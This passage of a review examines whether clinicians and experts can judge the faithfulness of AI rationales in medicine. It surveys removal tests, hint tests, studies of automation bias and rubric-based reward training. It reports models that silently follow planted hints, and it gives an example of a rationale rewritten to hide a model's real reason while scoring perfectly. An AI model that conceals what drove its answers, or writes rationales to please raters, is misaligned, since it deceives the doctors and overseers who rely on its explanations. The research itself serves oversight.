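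Some answers may also have changed by chance. When Bolla and colleagues asked OpenBioLLM the same question ten times, it gave its usual answer only 73% of the time, so repetition alone would change its answer about 27% of the time. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If the removal runs used the same random sampling, OpenBioLLM's score could be almost entirely noise. MedGemma changed its answer only 4% of the time on repetition but 23% of the time after a removal, so its score is more informative.

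In the repeated runs, a model's lists of concepts for the same question overlapped very little, with averages between 0.03 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Different wording for the same concept may account for part of the low overlap. Even so, a doctor who thinks a model reasons as she does might have thought otherwise if she had seen another run with the same answer.

### Planting a hint

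In a hint test, the tester adds an influence that has no place in a medical argument and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question naming one option as the correct answer. When the named option was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Rationale mentioned the hint |
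|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The last column comes from an automatic search for phrases such as "the hint suggests", so it may miss subtle mentions. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, all three models got nearly every question right, and the search found no mention of the hint in their rationales.

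These results are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal test, because the testers know that the hint changed the answer. A reader who sees only the rationale has no sign that a hint was involved. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on a mathematics problem. Without a hint, the model chose the wrong option. With a hint pointing to the right one, it wrote a coherent derivation that an examiner would have had no reason to mark down, and it never mentioned the hint.

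A chatbot that follows an explicit hint may only be doing what its user seems to want, so the high compliance rates are not shocking in themselves. Afolabi and colleagues did not test the subtler hints that clinicians usually give, such as a question that reveals the doctor suspects sepsis.

Hint tests detect only the influence that the tester planted, and only if it changes the model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, giving the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. In the questions that followed, the models wrongly chose B no more than 2% of the time, so there was almost no influence for the rationales to mention. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests will become useless as models improve, because better models are harder to sway with cues. A model that hints no longer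 sway may still give unfaithful reasons for its other answers.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a test based on what a reader learns from an explanation. If a model says that it predicted heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be able to predict its answer for a similar but younger patient. The test compares how well a predictor does with and without the explanation:

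gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 33%. The gain is zero if the explanations don't change accuracy and negative if they lower it.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real data on health, employment and income. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. The gain was between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it would behave.

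But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not actively intervening. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The explanation was clear, and quite a few moral philosophers would have approved of it.

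Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for instance from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 family and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They stress this drop, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. It is just as important here that about nine-tenths of the gain remained, even though the model writing the explanations had no access to how the other model reached its answer.

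A sensible explanation, whoever gives it, therefore helps to predict what a sensible model will do. The persuasion view's opponents have a fair point here, since plausible reasons are often a decent guide to behaviour. They are less useful when a model behaves unusually, like the sepsis model that relies on late tests, which is when a hospital most needs a warning.

All five predictors were language models, so the study cannot show how well doctors would do. The method would still suit doctors, because their predictions can be checked, whereas their ratings of a rationale might reflect only its style.

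### Readers who looked for the real reasons

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can see which parts of a model's reasoning matter. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school mathematics problems in writing. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. Readers then saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one that had influenced the target. As a clue, they also saw how the target changed when that sentence was deleted.

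Eighty readers answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

The researchers recruited the readers through the recruitment site Prolific. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. The problems were easy and didn't require professional expertise. Readers with a background in science or technology scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Familiarity with AI reasoning texts made no difference either.

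There is reason to doubt that experts would do better on cases from their own profession. The readers in this experiment understood the mathematics and still could not see what had influenced the model. A doctor's training tells her which facts *should* lead to a diagnosis, and the readers already had that kind of knowledge about the school problems. Someone who practised on one model with feedback might learn what tends to influence it, but neither this experiment nor ordinary medical experience provides that practice.

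The task was also unusual, and its difficulty may exaggerate the problem. In one question, the model is working out how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most people would pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began to plan its next move instead of writing the target sentence. Removing the sentence about sprint length had no effect, presumably because the original problem also gave the length. The test therefore measures what influences the model's next sentence, whereas a doctor wants to know which facts determined the final answer. Readers might be better at identifying those facts.

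Performance also depended on whose reasoning they read. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21%, below chance, on Qwen-3's.

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts in model reasoning read over 1,000 reasoning texts and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, or an argument that seemed to work backwards from a fixed answer. After they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, they agreed very closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. This shows that two people can learn to apply the same criteria, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the model's internal reasoning.

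Angdembay and colleagues compared these labels with a removal test, which measures how much the probability of the model's answer shifts when one reasoning step is removed, averaged over all the steps in a text. A large shift should mean that the answer depended on the stated reasoning. In random pairs of one text that the experts labeled "faithful" and one they labeled "unfaithful", the "faithful" text had the larger average shift only 35% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

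Either the experts or the test could be wrong. Among correct answers, the average shift was 0.23 for texts that the experts considered faithful and 0.41 for those they considered unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can work out the answer without one of the steps, so removing it makes little difference. If so, the removal test penalises competence, as the exam-question scores seemed to.

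The experts labeled 45% of the texts with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers, and 69% of all the "unfaithful" labels were on wrong answers. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, or the experts may have mistaken errors in reasoning for unfaithfulness. In the medical exam results, by contrast, the reasons for wrong answers passed the removal test more often than those for right answers. The models and questions were different, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to trust either as a measure of how faithfulness varies with correctness.

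Trained readers may still notice something real in some texts. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on some models' internal activity to recognise answers that a hint had secretly changed. For certain models, the classifiers also picked out texts that the experts had labelled unfaithful, although this also depended on the source of the hints.

In Aziz's master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (2026), eight participants rated explanations of why a system had classified online posts as hate speech. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with a "ground truth" score. That score was based on words that other people had marked as hateful, and the system may have relied on quite different words. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human reasons in this way. The result is better evidence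 that these participants did not reward explanations for matching other people's reasons than that they could not recognize faithful ones, though a study with eight participants can't establish much about either.

### What the five physicians rated

Afolabi and colleagues ran both perturbation tests and a physician survey, but they did not compare the two. In the survey, five physicians rated the three models' answers to 30 questions that people had posted on AskDocs, a public medical forum. These answers were short replies to patients, and the physicians never saw the exam rationales from the removal and hint tests.

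They scored each reply from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, suitable urgency and potential harm, and flagged any invented facts or silently corrected errors. Afolabi and colleagues describe some of this as expert-assessed faithfulness. But none of the scores measured the process that produced the reply, and a reply can be logical, accurate and safe whatever that process was.

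Physicians rated all three models between 4.0 and 4.1 for logical consistency. ChatGPT-5 scored highest for accuracy, at 4.0, compared with 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini. In the hint test, ChatGPT-5 never mentioned a hint and Claude often did. Comparing these results can't show whether physicians prefer less open models, because there were only three models and the two parts used different questions and had no rationales in common.

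The exam data could support a much better test. On 9 to 14 questions per model, a correct hint changed the model's answer to the right one, and none of the rationales mentioned the hint. Physicians could compare those rationales with ones for questions that the model had answered correctly without help. Because the answers in both groups would be correct, correctness could not explain a difference in the physicians' marks. Researchers could use the existing method, but they would need more questions, matched for difficulty.

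In an October 2026 review of methods for scoring clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested faithfulness by removing evidence. They apparently missed a September paper by Bolla and colleagues, which also used exam questions and no human raters, but two studies are still very few. Jiang and colleagues add that scoring tools in medical education rest on the assumption that a trainee's written reasons meaningfully reflect her thinking. They also note that a checklist can verify what a model's text contains but not why the model wrote it.

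### Spotting a mistake is a different skill

Experts can notice that a model is wrong much more easily than they can tell that its rationale is unfaithful. In *CLExEval*, two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored two models' reasoning about 40 rare cases. Each case had five versions, ranging from the full story to one missing most of the important clues. As the clues were removed, GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95% to 32.5%.

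On the barest version, the panel gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 0.881 out of 1 for communication but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision. The researchers call this gap an "evaluation illusion", but the panel was evidently not misled, since it recognised that the writing was clear and still marked down the wrong diagnoses.

Not every part of the rubric separated style from substance so well. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.5 for the depth of its justification, even when its diagnosis was wrong. A hospital that averaged all seven scores could therefore give a wrong answer a respectable score. Some of those high marks for justification may have been fair, though, because the masking left few clues and a wrong diagnosis could still be a reasonable guess from them.

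The panel probably knew the correct diagnosis for each case, an advantage that a working doctor lacks. The four clinicians who prepared the cases had identified the diagnoses, and they seem to have been the scorers as well. Knowing the correct diagnosis makes it easier to see through a convincing argument for a wrong one.

*CLExEval* also reports that in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers, the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A careful reader can spot this mismatch without testing the model. It looks like unfaithfulness, but the instructions required the model to consider three to five possible diagnoses before choosing one. A doctor who lists pyloric atresia, a blockage at the stomach's exit, and then wrongly chooses another condition has made an error of judgment but has not misreported her reasons.

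Physicians can also find faults one step at a time. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a senior and a junior physician labelled 305 segments of a model's reasoning about real patients as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true. The study used their labels as the standard for testing automatic checkers, so it could not measure how many faults the physicians missed. The physicians also did not judge whether any segment had influenced the model's recommendation.

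A rationale can be unfaithful without containing any errors, like the fever rationale from the model that relies on the clock. A faithful rationale can also be medically wrong, as when the pneumonia model gives asthma as a sign of low risk, and a doctor would rightly mark it down. The legal expert who rejected fragments that scored well on faithfulness tests was in a similar position. If a model's real reasons are bad or merely odd, experts' skill at spotting errors can lead them to prefer an unfaithful rationale.

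### How much one approval should change a belief

Suppose a hospital thinks that there is a 50% chance that a rationale is faithful, and a doctor then approves it. No study has measured how often experts approve of each type, so the following figures are invented. If experts approve 80% of faithful rationales and 75% of unfaithful ones, the chance that this one is faithful becomes

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.40 / 0.775 ≈ 52%.

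The doctor's approval has changed the hospital's belief by less than two percentage points. Her disapproval would change it slightly more, to about 44%, because experts reject few rationales of either type.

Expert approval is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that experts approve faithful rationales more often than unfaithful ones, however high the overall approval rate is. For an approval to raise the hospital's confidence that a rationale is faithful from 50% to 90%, experts would have to approve faithful rationales nine times as often as unfaithful ones. If they approve 80% of the faithful ones, they can approve no more than about 9% of the unfaithful ones.

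More reviewers help only if their judgments are independent. Ten independent approvals at the invented rates would raise the chance of faithfulness to about 66%. But doctors who trained on the same textbooks tend to find the same rationales convincing, and the readers of the mathematics texts often agreed on the wrong sentence. If all ten doctors would always agree, the nine additional approvals add no information, and the chance of faithfulness stays at 52%.

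A study would need roughly 1,100 rationales of each type, with independent ratings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as five percentage points. The comparison by Yeo and colleagues, with 50 pairs, could easily have missed a gap that small. Experts may therefore have a slight, still unmeasured ability to tell the two types apart, but it would hardly help them judge a single rationale.

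Experts could even approve unfaithful rationales more often than faithful ones. If they approved 70% of faithful rationales and 80% of unfaithful ones, an approval would lower the chance that a rationale is faithful from 50% to 47%. This is most likely for models whose real reasons look strange to experts.

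## When the model is wrong, do its explanations mislead experts?

Wrong advice from a model usually lowers experts' accuracy, and a written explanation sometimes makes them more likely to follow it. Experts also reject a lot of correct advice. The experiments directly tested how clinicians act on right and wrong advice. They give only indirect evidence about whether clinicians favor explanations that mirror their own reasoning, because none of the main experiments compared the model's reasons with the reasons each clinician would have given.

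### Two biases, two kinds of error

Suppose a doctor has correctly judged that a ward patient has sepsis, but the model reports a low risk because the patient's blood pressure and lactate are normal. If she changes her mind, automation bias is the likely cause. Now suppose she wrongly thinks the patient is safe, and the model reports a high risk because staff ordered a laboratory test at eleven at night. If she dismisses the warning because she would never give such a reason herself, confirmation bias is the likely cause.

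| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert is right at first** | They agree, and neither bias leads to a wrong answer | She gives up a right answer (automation bias) |
| **The expert is wrong at first** | She keeps her wrong answer (confirmation bias) | She keeps her own error (confirmation bias) or adopts the model's (automation bias) |

When the expert and the model make the same mistake, both biases should lead her to keep it. She may also become more confident in it, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study did.

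A little algebra shows how the two errors combine. Let *h* be the share of an expert's first judgments that are right, and *p* the share of the model's advice that is right. Let *g* be how often she accepts right advice after starting out wrong, and *b* how often she gives in to wrong advice after starting out right. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

change in accuracy = *g* × *p* × (1 − *h*) − *b* × (1 − *p*) × *h*.

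Confirmation bias reduces her accuracy by lowering *g*, and automation bias reduces it by raising *b*. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and she gives way in half of these disagreements, whoever is right. Her accuracy rises to 75%. If a more persuasive explanation makes her give way 80% of the time, her accuracy rises to 78%. Yet she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she abandons more of her correct judgments. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful.

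### Skin photographs, lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran two experiments with 776 people in total for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles. The model was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

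| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

One model made the diagnoses, and a second, GPT-4V, received each diagnosis and generated a written justification for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. One explanation shown to participants described the two halves of a harmless mole as not matching, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

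Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice. The explanations still helped lay people on average, because the model was right 83% of the time. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do more harm than good with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

The other experiment involved 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years' experience. They had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, and could list three possibilities. Wrong predictions from the model had almost no effect on their accuracy, regardless of the explanation given. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall".

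But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because without the model they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also held for the photographs the model got wrong, their accuracy on those could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had copied every mistake. When a physician replaced her own wrong answer with the model's, her accuracy stayed the same, so the accuracy figures would not show that she had followed it.

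The figures show much more clearly that the physicians passed over good advice. The model was right about 79% of the time, but with its help they put the right disease first only about 33% of the time. So in at least 46% of cases, the physician ranked another diagnosis above the model's correct one. They did much better when all three of their answers counted, rising from 16% to about 60%, so many apparently kept their own diagnosis first and listed the model's below it. That may have been reasonable caution about a system that was new to them.

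Xu explains the physicians' resilience by saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her own training, "so a bad explanation gets caught" (quoted in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) similarly reports that clinicians resisted explanations that didn't match their own judgment.

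Checking the model's reasons against her own protects a physician only when her judgment is right. If she is wrong, correct advice will also come with reasons that clash with hers, and she will reject it too. On these photographs, a clash was a poor sign of bad advice. Assuming the physicians' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the model was right and the physician wrong about 29 times as often as the reverse. Physicians who can examine a patient and take a history would do better, so a clash would be a more reliable sign of bad advice for them.

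Physicians gained 17.7 points when the model's prediction came with a written explanation and 25.8 points when it came alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Written explanations seemed to improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI, though the 0.49 appears to come from only about 26 people.

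Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to make their own diagnosis before or after seeing the model's answer. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the model's answer first raised the share who were "deferential" by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any format. The study counted a physician as deferential if she was right only when the model was right. This measure is crude for such a hard task. A physician who ignored the model completely would have had about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every one of the two or three photographs with wrong advice, so she would usually have counted as deferential. With around 19 physicians in each group, a 19-point difference is only three or four people.

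### The explanations that doctors preferred

Doctors can prefer the kind of explanation that makes them worst at catching errors. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but had not specialised in radiology. Each participant reviewed 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was there. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every format, but the participants believed they were using four different models.

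Participants liked the written explanations best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, and the heat maps least, at 3.11. They even ranked having no explanation slightly above the heat maps. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

Average accuracy did not differ clearly between the formats. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants did 7.3 points worse with a written explanation alone than with a written explanation and a heat map together, and 6.2 points worse than with a heat map alone.

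Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can be correct and still support a wrong answer, for example by accurately describing a shadow on the lung that has some other cause. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with one of the more correct written explanations than when it came with none. Checking each statement against the X-ray would not have protected them, because the statements were mostly true.

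When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants were more accurate with written explanations than with the alternatives, and their accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps. They seem to have overlooked mistakes in the text, which helped them when the suggestion was right. Text probably raised both *g* and *b* in the formula, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

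When a right suggestion came with a good explanation, or a wrong one with a poor explanation, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with both text and a heat map than with text alone. Perhaps errors are easier to notice when a heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung than when the only explanation is a fluent sentence.

The model had learned to write its explanations from radiologists' reports, so the text read somewhat like an expert's. It could have persuaded people for that reason, or because sentences are easier to follow than heat maps. Kayser and colleagues also did not record what participants thought before they saw the suggestion, so some who agreed with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it.

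### Step-by-step reasons and lists of possibilities

Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasons in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists and assigned each one to work alone or with one kind of output from GPT-4, now an old model.

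| Output from GPT-4 | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures barely support this, since radiologists with step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those with almost no explanation. They did accept right diagnoses more often, 91% to 94% of the time compared with 81% to 90%. The step-by-step output was also right in one more case out of 20, which by itself would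 have raised the radiologists' scores.

When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group no longer had a clear advantage. The group still had one when they instead adjusted statistically for the model's correctness. The model made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning and five with the bare diagnosis, so these comparisons depend heavily on a few cases.

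The list of possible diagnoses is the format closest to ordinary clinical reasoning, in which doctors compare several conditions before choosing one. Radiologists were most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it topped such a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth, though familiarity with the format might also have made radiologists less careful. The lists were also wrong on more cases, and radiologists may have got some of those cases wrong anyway.

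Radiologists in all three groups rated the model's output about equally helpful. A hospital could not have told from those ratings that one format was far more likely than the others to lead radiologists to adopt the model's errors.

### Trials with planted errors

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The advice was correct in every case for half of them and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other half. About 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

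Physicians given correct advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors. The errors affected only three of the six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the overall gap of 14 points implies a gap of about 29 points on the flawed cases.

That gap may overstate the harm from wrong advice. No group worked without AI, and correct advice may have saved some physicians in the comparison group from their own mistakes. Physicians in the other group who made the same mistakes without that help would widen the gap even though the AI hadn't misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy below it, so at least some participants must have given up right answers.

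Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating that three other language models had given each piece of advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

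The physicians evidently had the knowledge to do better once the traffic light showed them where to look. But some may have just deferred to the light, which would be automation bias towards a more reliable aid. Testing this would require a version of the trial with misleading lights.

Clinicians can also distrust advice and accept it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, ten of them right and 11 deliberately wrong. Before learning which recommendations were wrong, participants rated the wrong ones 0.77 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point trust scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the right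 ones, or 13% if unanswered cases don't count as rejections.

In a hospital, a model would be right much more often than it was here. Suppose it made 1,000 recommendations and 900 were right. Clinicians who rejected recommendations at the same rates as these participants would stop 50 of the 100 wrong ones, but they would also reject about 150 right ones. That might be acceptable if the errors were dangerous and a rejection only meant a second look, but not if a rejection delayed treatment.

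The study is limited because the recruiting company did not verify participants' qualifications, many nurses do not usually make diagnoses, and participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Choudhury and colleagues also did not ask participants for an initial judgment without the AI, so nobody knows how many would have chosen the wrong answer on their own.

### Does experience protect?

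In several studies, experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not remove it. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

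*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Of the ten studies that looked at how often experts followed the AI's advice, five found that they followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear pattern.

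Neither result shows that expertise protects people from wrong advice. An expert who is usually right has less to gain from good advice, because the term 1 − *h* in the formula is small. Someone who follows all advice less often will avoid some errors but also miss some useful advice. The more relevant finding is that experts were less likely to follow *incorrect* advice, but Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that reported this.

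Xu and colleagues gave their physicians' task to 320 medical students and classed more of the students than of the physicians as deferential. The students may have been more easily swayed, or they may have known less dermatology, since anyone who can't identify the disease on their own is likely to be classed as deferential. In the nurses' study, participants with more than ten years' experience lowered their trust more sharply than less experienced participants did when the advice was wrong. Choudhury and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later work, and trust in their study was a poor guide to what participants accepted.

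Explanations had no consistent effect in Jackson and colleagues' review either. They improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians do worse when the advice was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained its wrong advice, as intended. In one study, the experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse. That is a single result, and struggling experts may have been more grateful for help, but it is a reason not to assume that an explanation helped experts because they approved of it.

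### When each bias dominates

Whether experts are misled seems to depend a lot on how firm their own judgment is when they get the advice. Jackson and colleagues mention two systems used in hospitals whose advice clinicians rejected when it conflicted with their first judgment, so patients did no better. They also cite a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which a chatbot outperformed physicians by itself but did not improve their performance when they used it. Confirmation bias could explain that result, but so could physicians not knowing what to ask the chatbot.

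Automation bias seems to be stronger when experts have not yet committed to a judgment, or have just watched the system get a run of cases right, as Dratsch's radiologists had. The nurses trusted advice less on cases they found hard, but on those cases their trust also differed less between right and wrong advice.

The evidence that wrong advice does harm is more consistent than the evidence that explanations strengthen either bias. Written explanations made Kayser's participants and Xu's lay readers more likely to accept errors. But adding reasons did not clearly change the police officers' trust, or how often clinicians agreed with the melanoma system when it was wrong.

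Nobody has yet varied resemblance in such an experiment, by supporting both right and wrong advice with either familiar or unfamiliar reasoning. If familiar reasoning raised *g* and *b* together, it would only be making her more compliant. If it raised *g* and lowered *b*, it would be helping her check the advice, as the shared-knowledge view predicts.

The timing of advice involves a similar trade-off. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend the opposite order because their participants deferred more when they saw the model's output first. Both findings could be correct if physicians who have not yet formed a view defer more often to both right and wrong advice. Early advice would then improve their accuracy when the model is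 better than they are at that kind of case and reduce it when the model is worse.

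## What happens when expert approval is used to score and train models?

Training a model to earn approval tends to raise its scores faster than the quality they are meant to measure, and in some medical experiments scores rose while the quality of the answers fell. But training on experts' criteria has also made models better at questions with known answers, so the effect depends heavily on how developers turn approval into a score. Nearly all the training experiments used language models as judges, so they are indirect evidence about experts. None varied how closely a rationale resembled a particular expert's reasoning.

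### From a judgment to a number

A developer can ask doctors to rate sepsis rationales from 1 to 5 and train the model to write the kind that gets high ratings. But one doctor's 4 may be another's 3, so many developers show raters two texts and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every text a score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

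probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)).

If doctors choose the fever rationale over the lactate rationale 73% of the time, it scores one point higher. The score doesn't record whether they chose it because it was sounder, longer or closer to their own thinking.

A rubric keeps more of that information. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with this reward:

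reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria.

An essential criterion had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If there were one criterion of each kind, a response that met all but the important one would score (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. A language model checked responses against the criteria, so no expert had to read the thousands of responses that training produced.

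Pooling many experts' marks changes the effect of resemblance but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the doctors on a panel start from fever and half from lactate, and each adds half a point to a rationale that follows her own reasoning. On average, the fever and lactate rationales each gain a quarter of a point, so the model learns no preference between them. The late-test rationale gains nothing because no doctor reasons that way, which puts it at a quarter-point disadvantage to the other two.

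A rubric could reduce the penalty by giving credit for any valid route to the diagnosis, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. They have not yet tested whether clinicians would apply their rubric consistently.

### How T-FIX scores a rationale

*T-FIX*, the benchmark of expert alignment, shows in detail how a profession's reasoning can become a number. Ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology helped Havaldar and colleagues to set the criteria. A language model drafted each list from the research literature, and the experts removed, added and revised items until they agreed. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 makes the illness more likely to progress quickly. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each rationale:

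1. It breaks the rationale into claims, each stating a single fact.
2. It removes claims that the patient's data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It compares each group with its criterion and labels the match complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
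5. Each claim takes the best score of any group it belongs to. A claim that was removed or fits no group scores 0.
6. The rationale's score is the average over all its claims.

The experts asked for the grouping step because some criteria require a combination of facts. For example, a patient must have at least two of the listed signs to meet the SIRS criteria, so a fever alone is a partial match.

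Suppose the sepsis model that relies on the timing of tests flags a patient, and a developer rewrites its rationale:

| Claim | Original rationale | Rewritten rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 72 | 1 | 1 |
| The patient has a fever | 0.5 | 1 |
| The patient looks distressed | 0 | Left out |
| Staff ordered a blood test at 11 p.m. | 0 | Left out |
| The patient's heart rate is 115 | Not mentioned | 1 |
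| **Average** | **1.5 / 4 = 0.375** | **3 / 3 = 1** |

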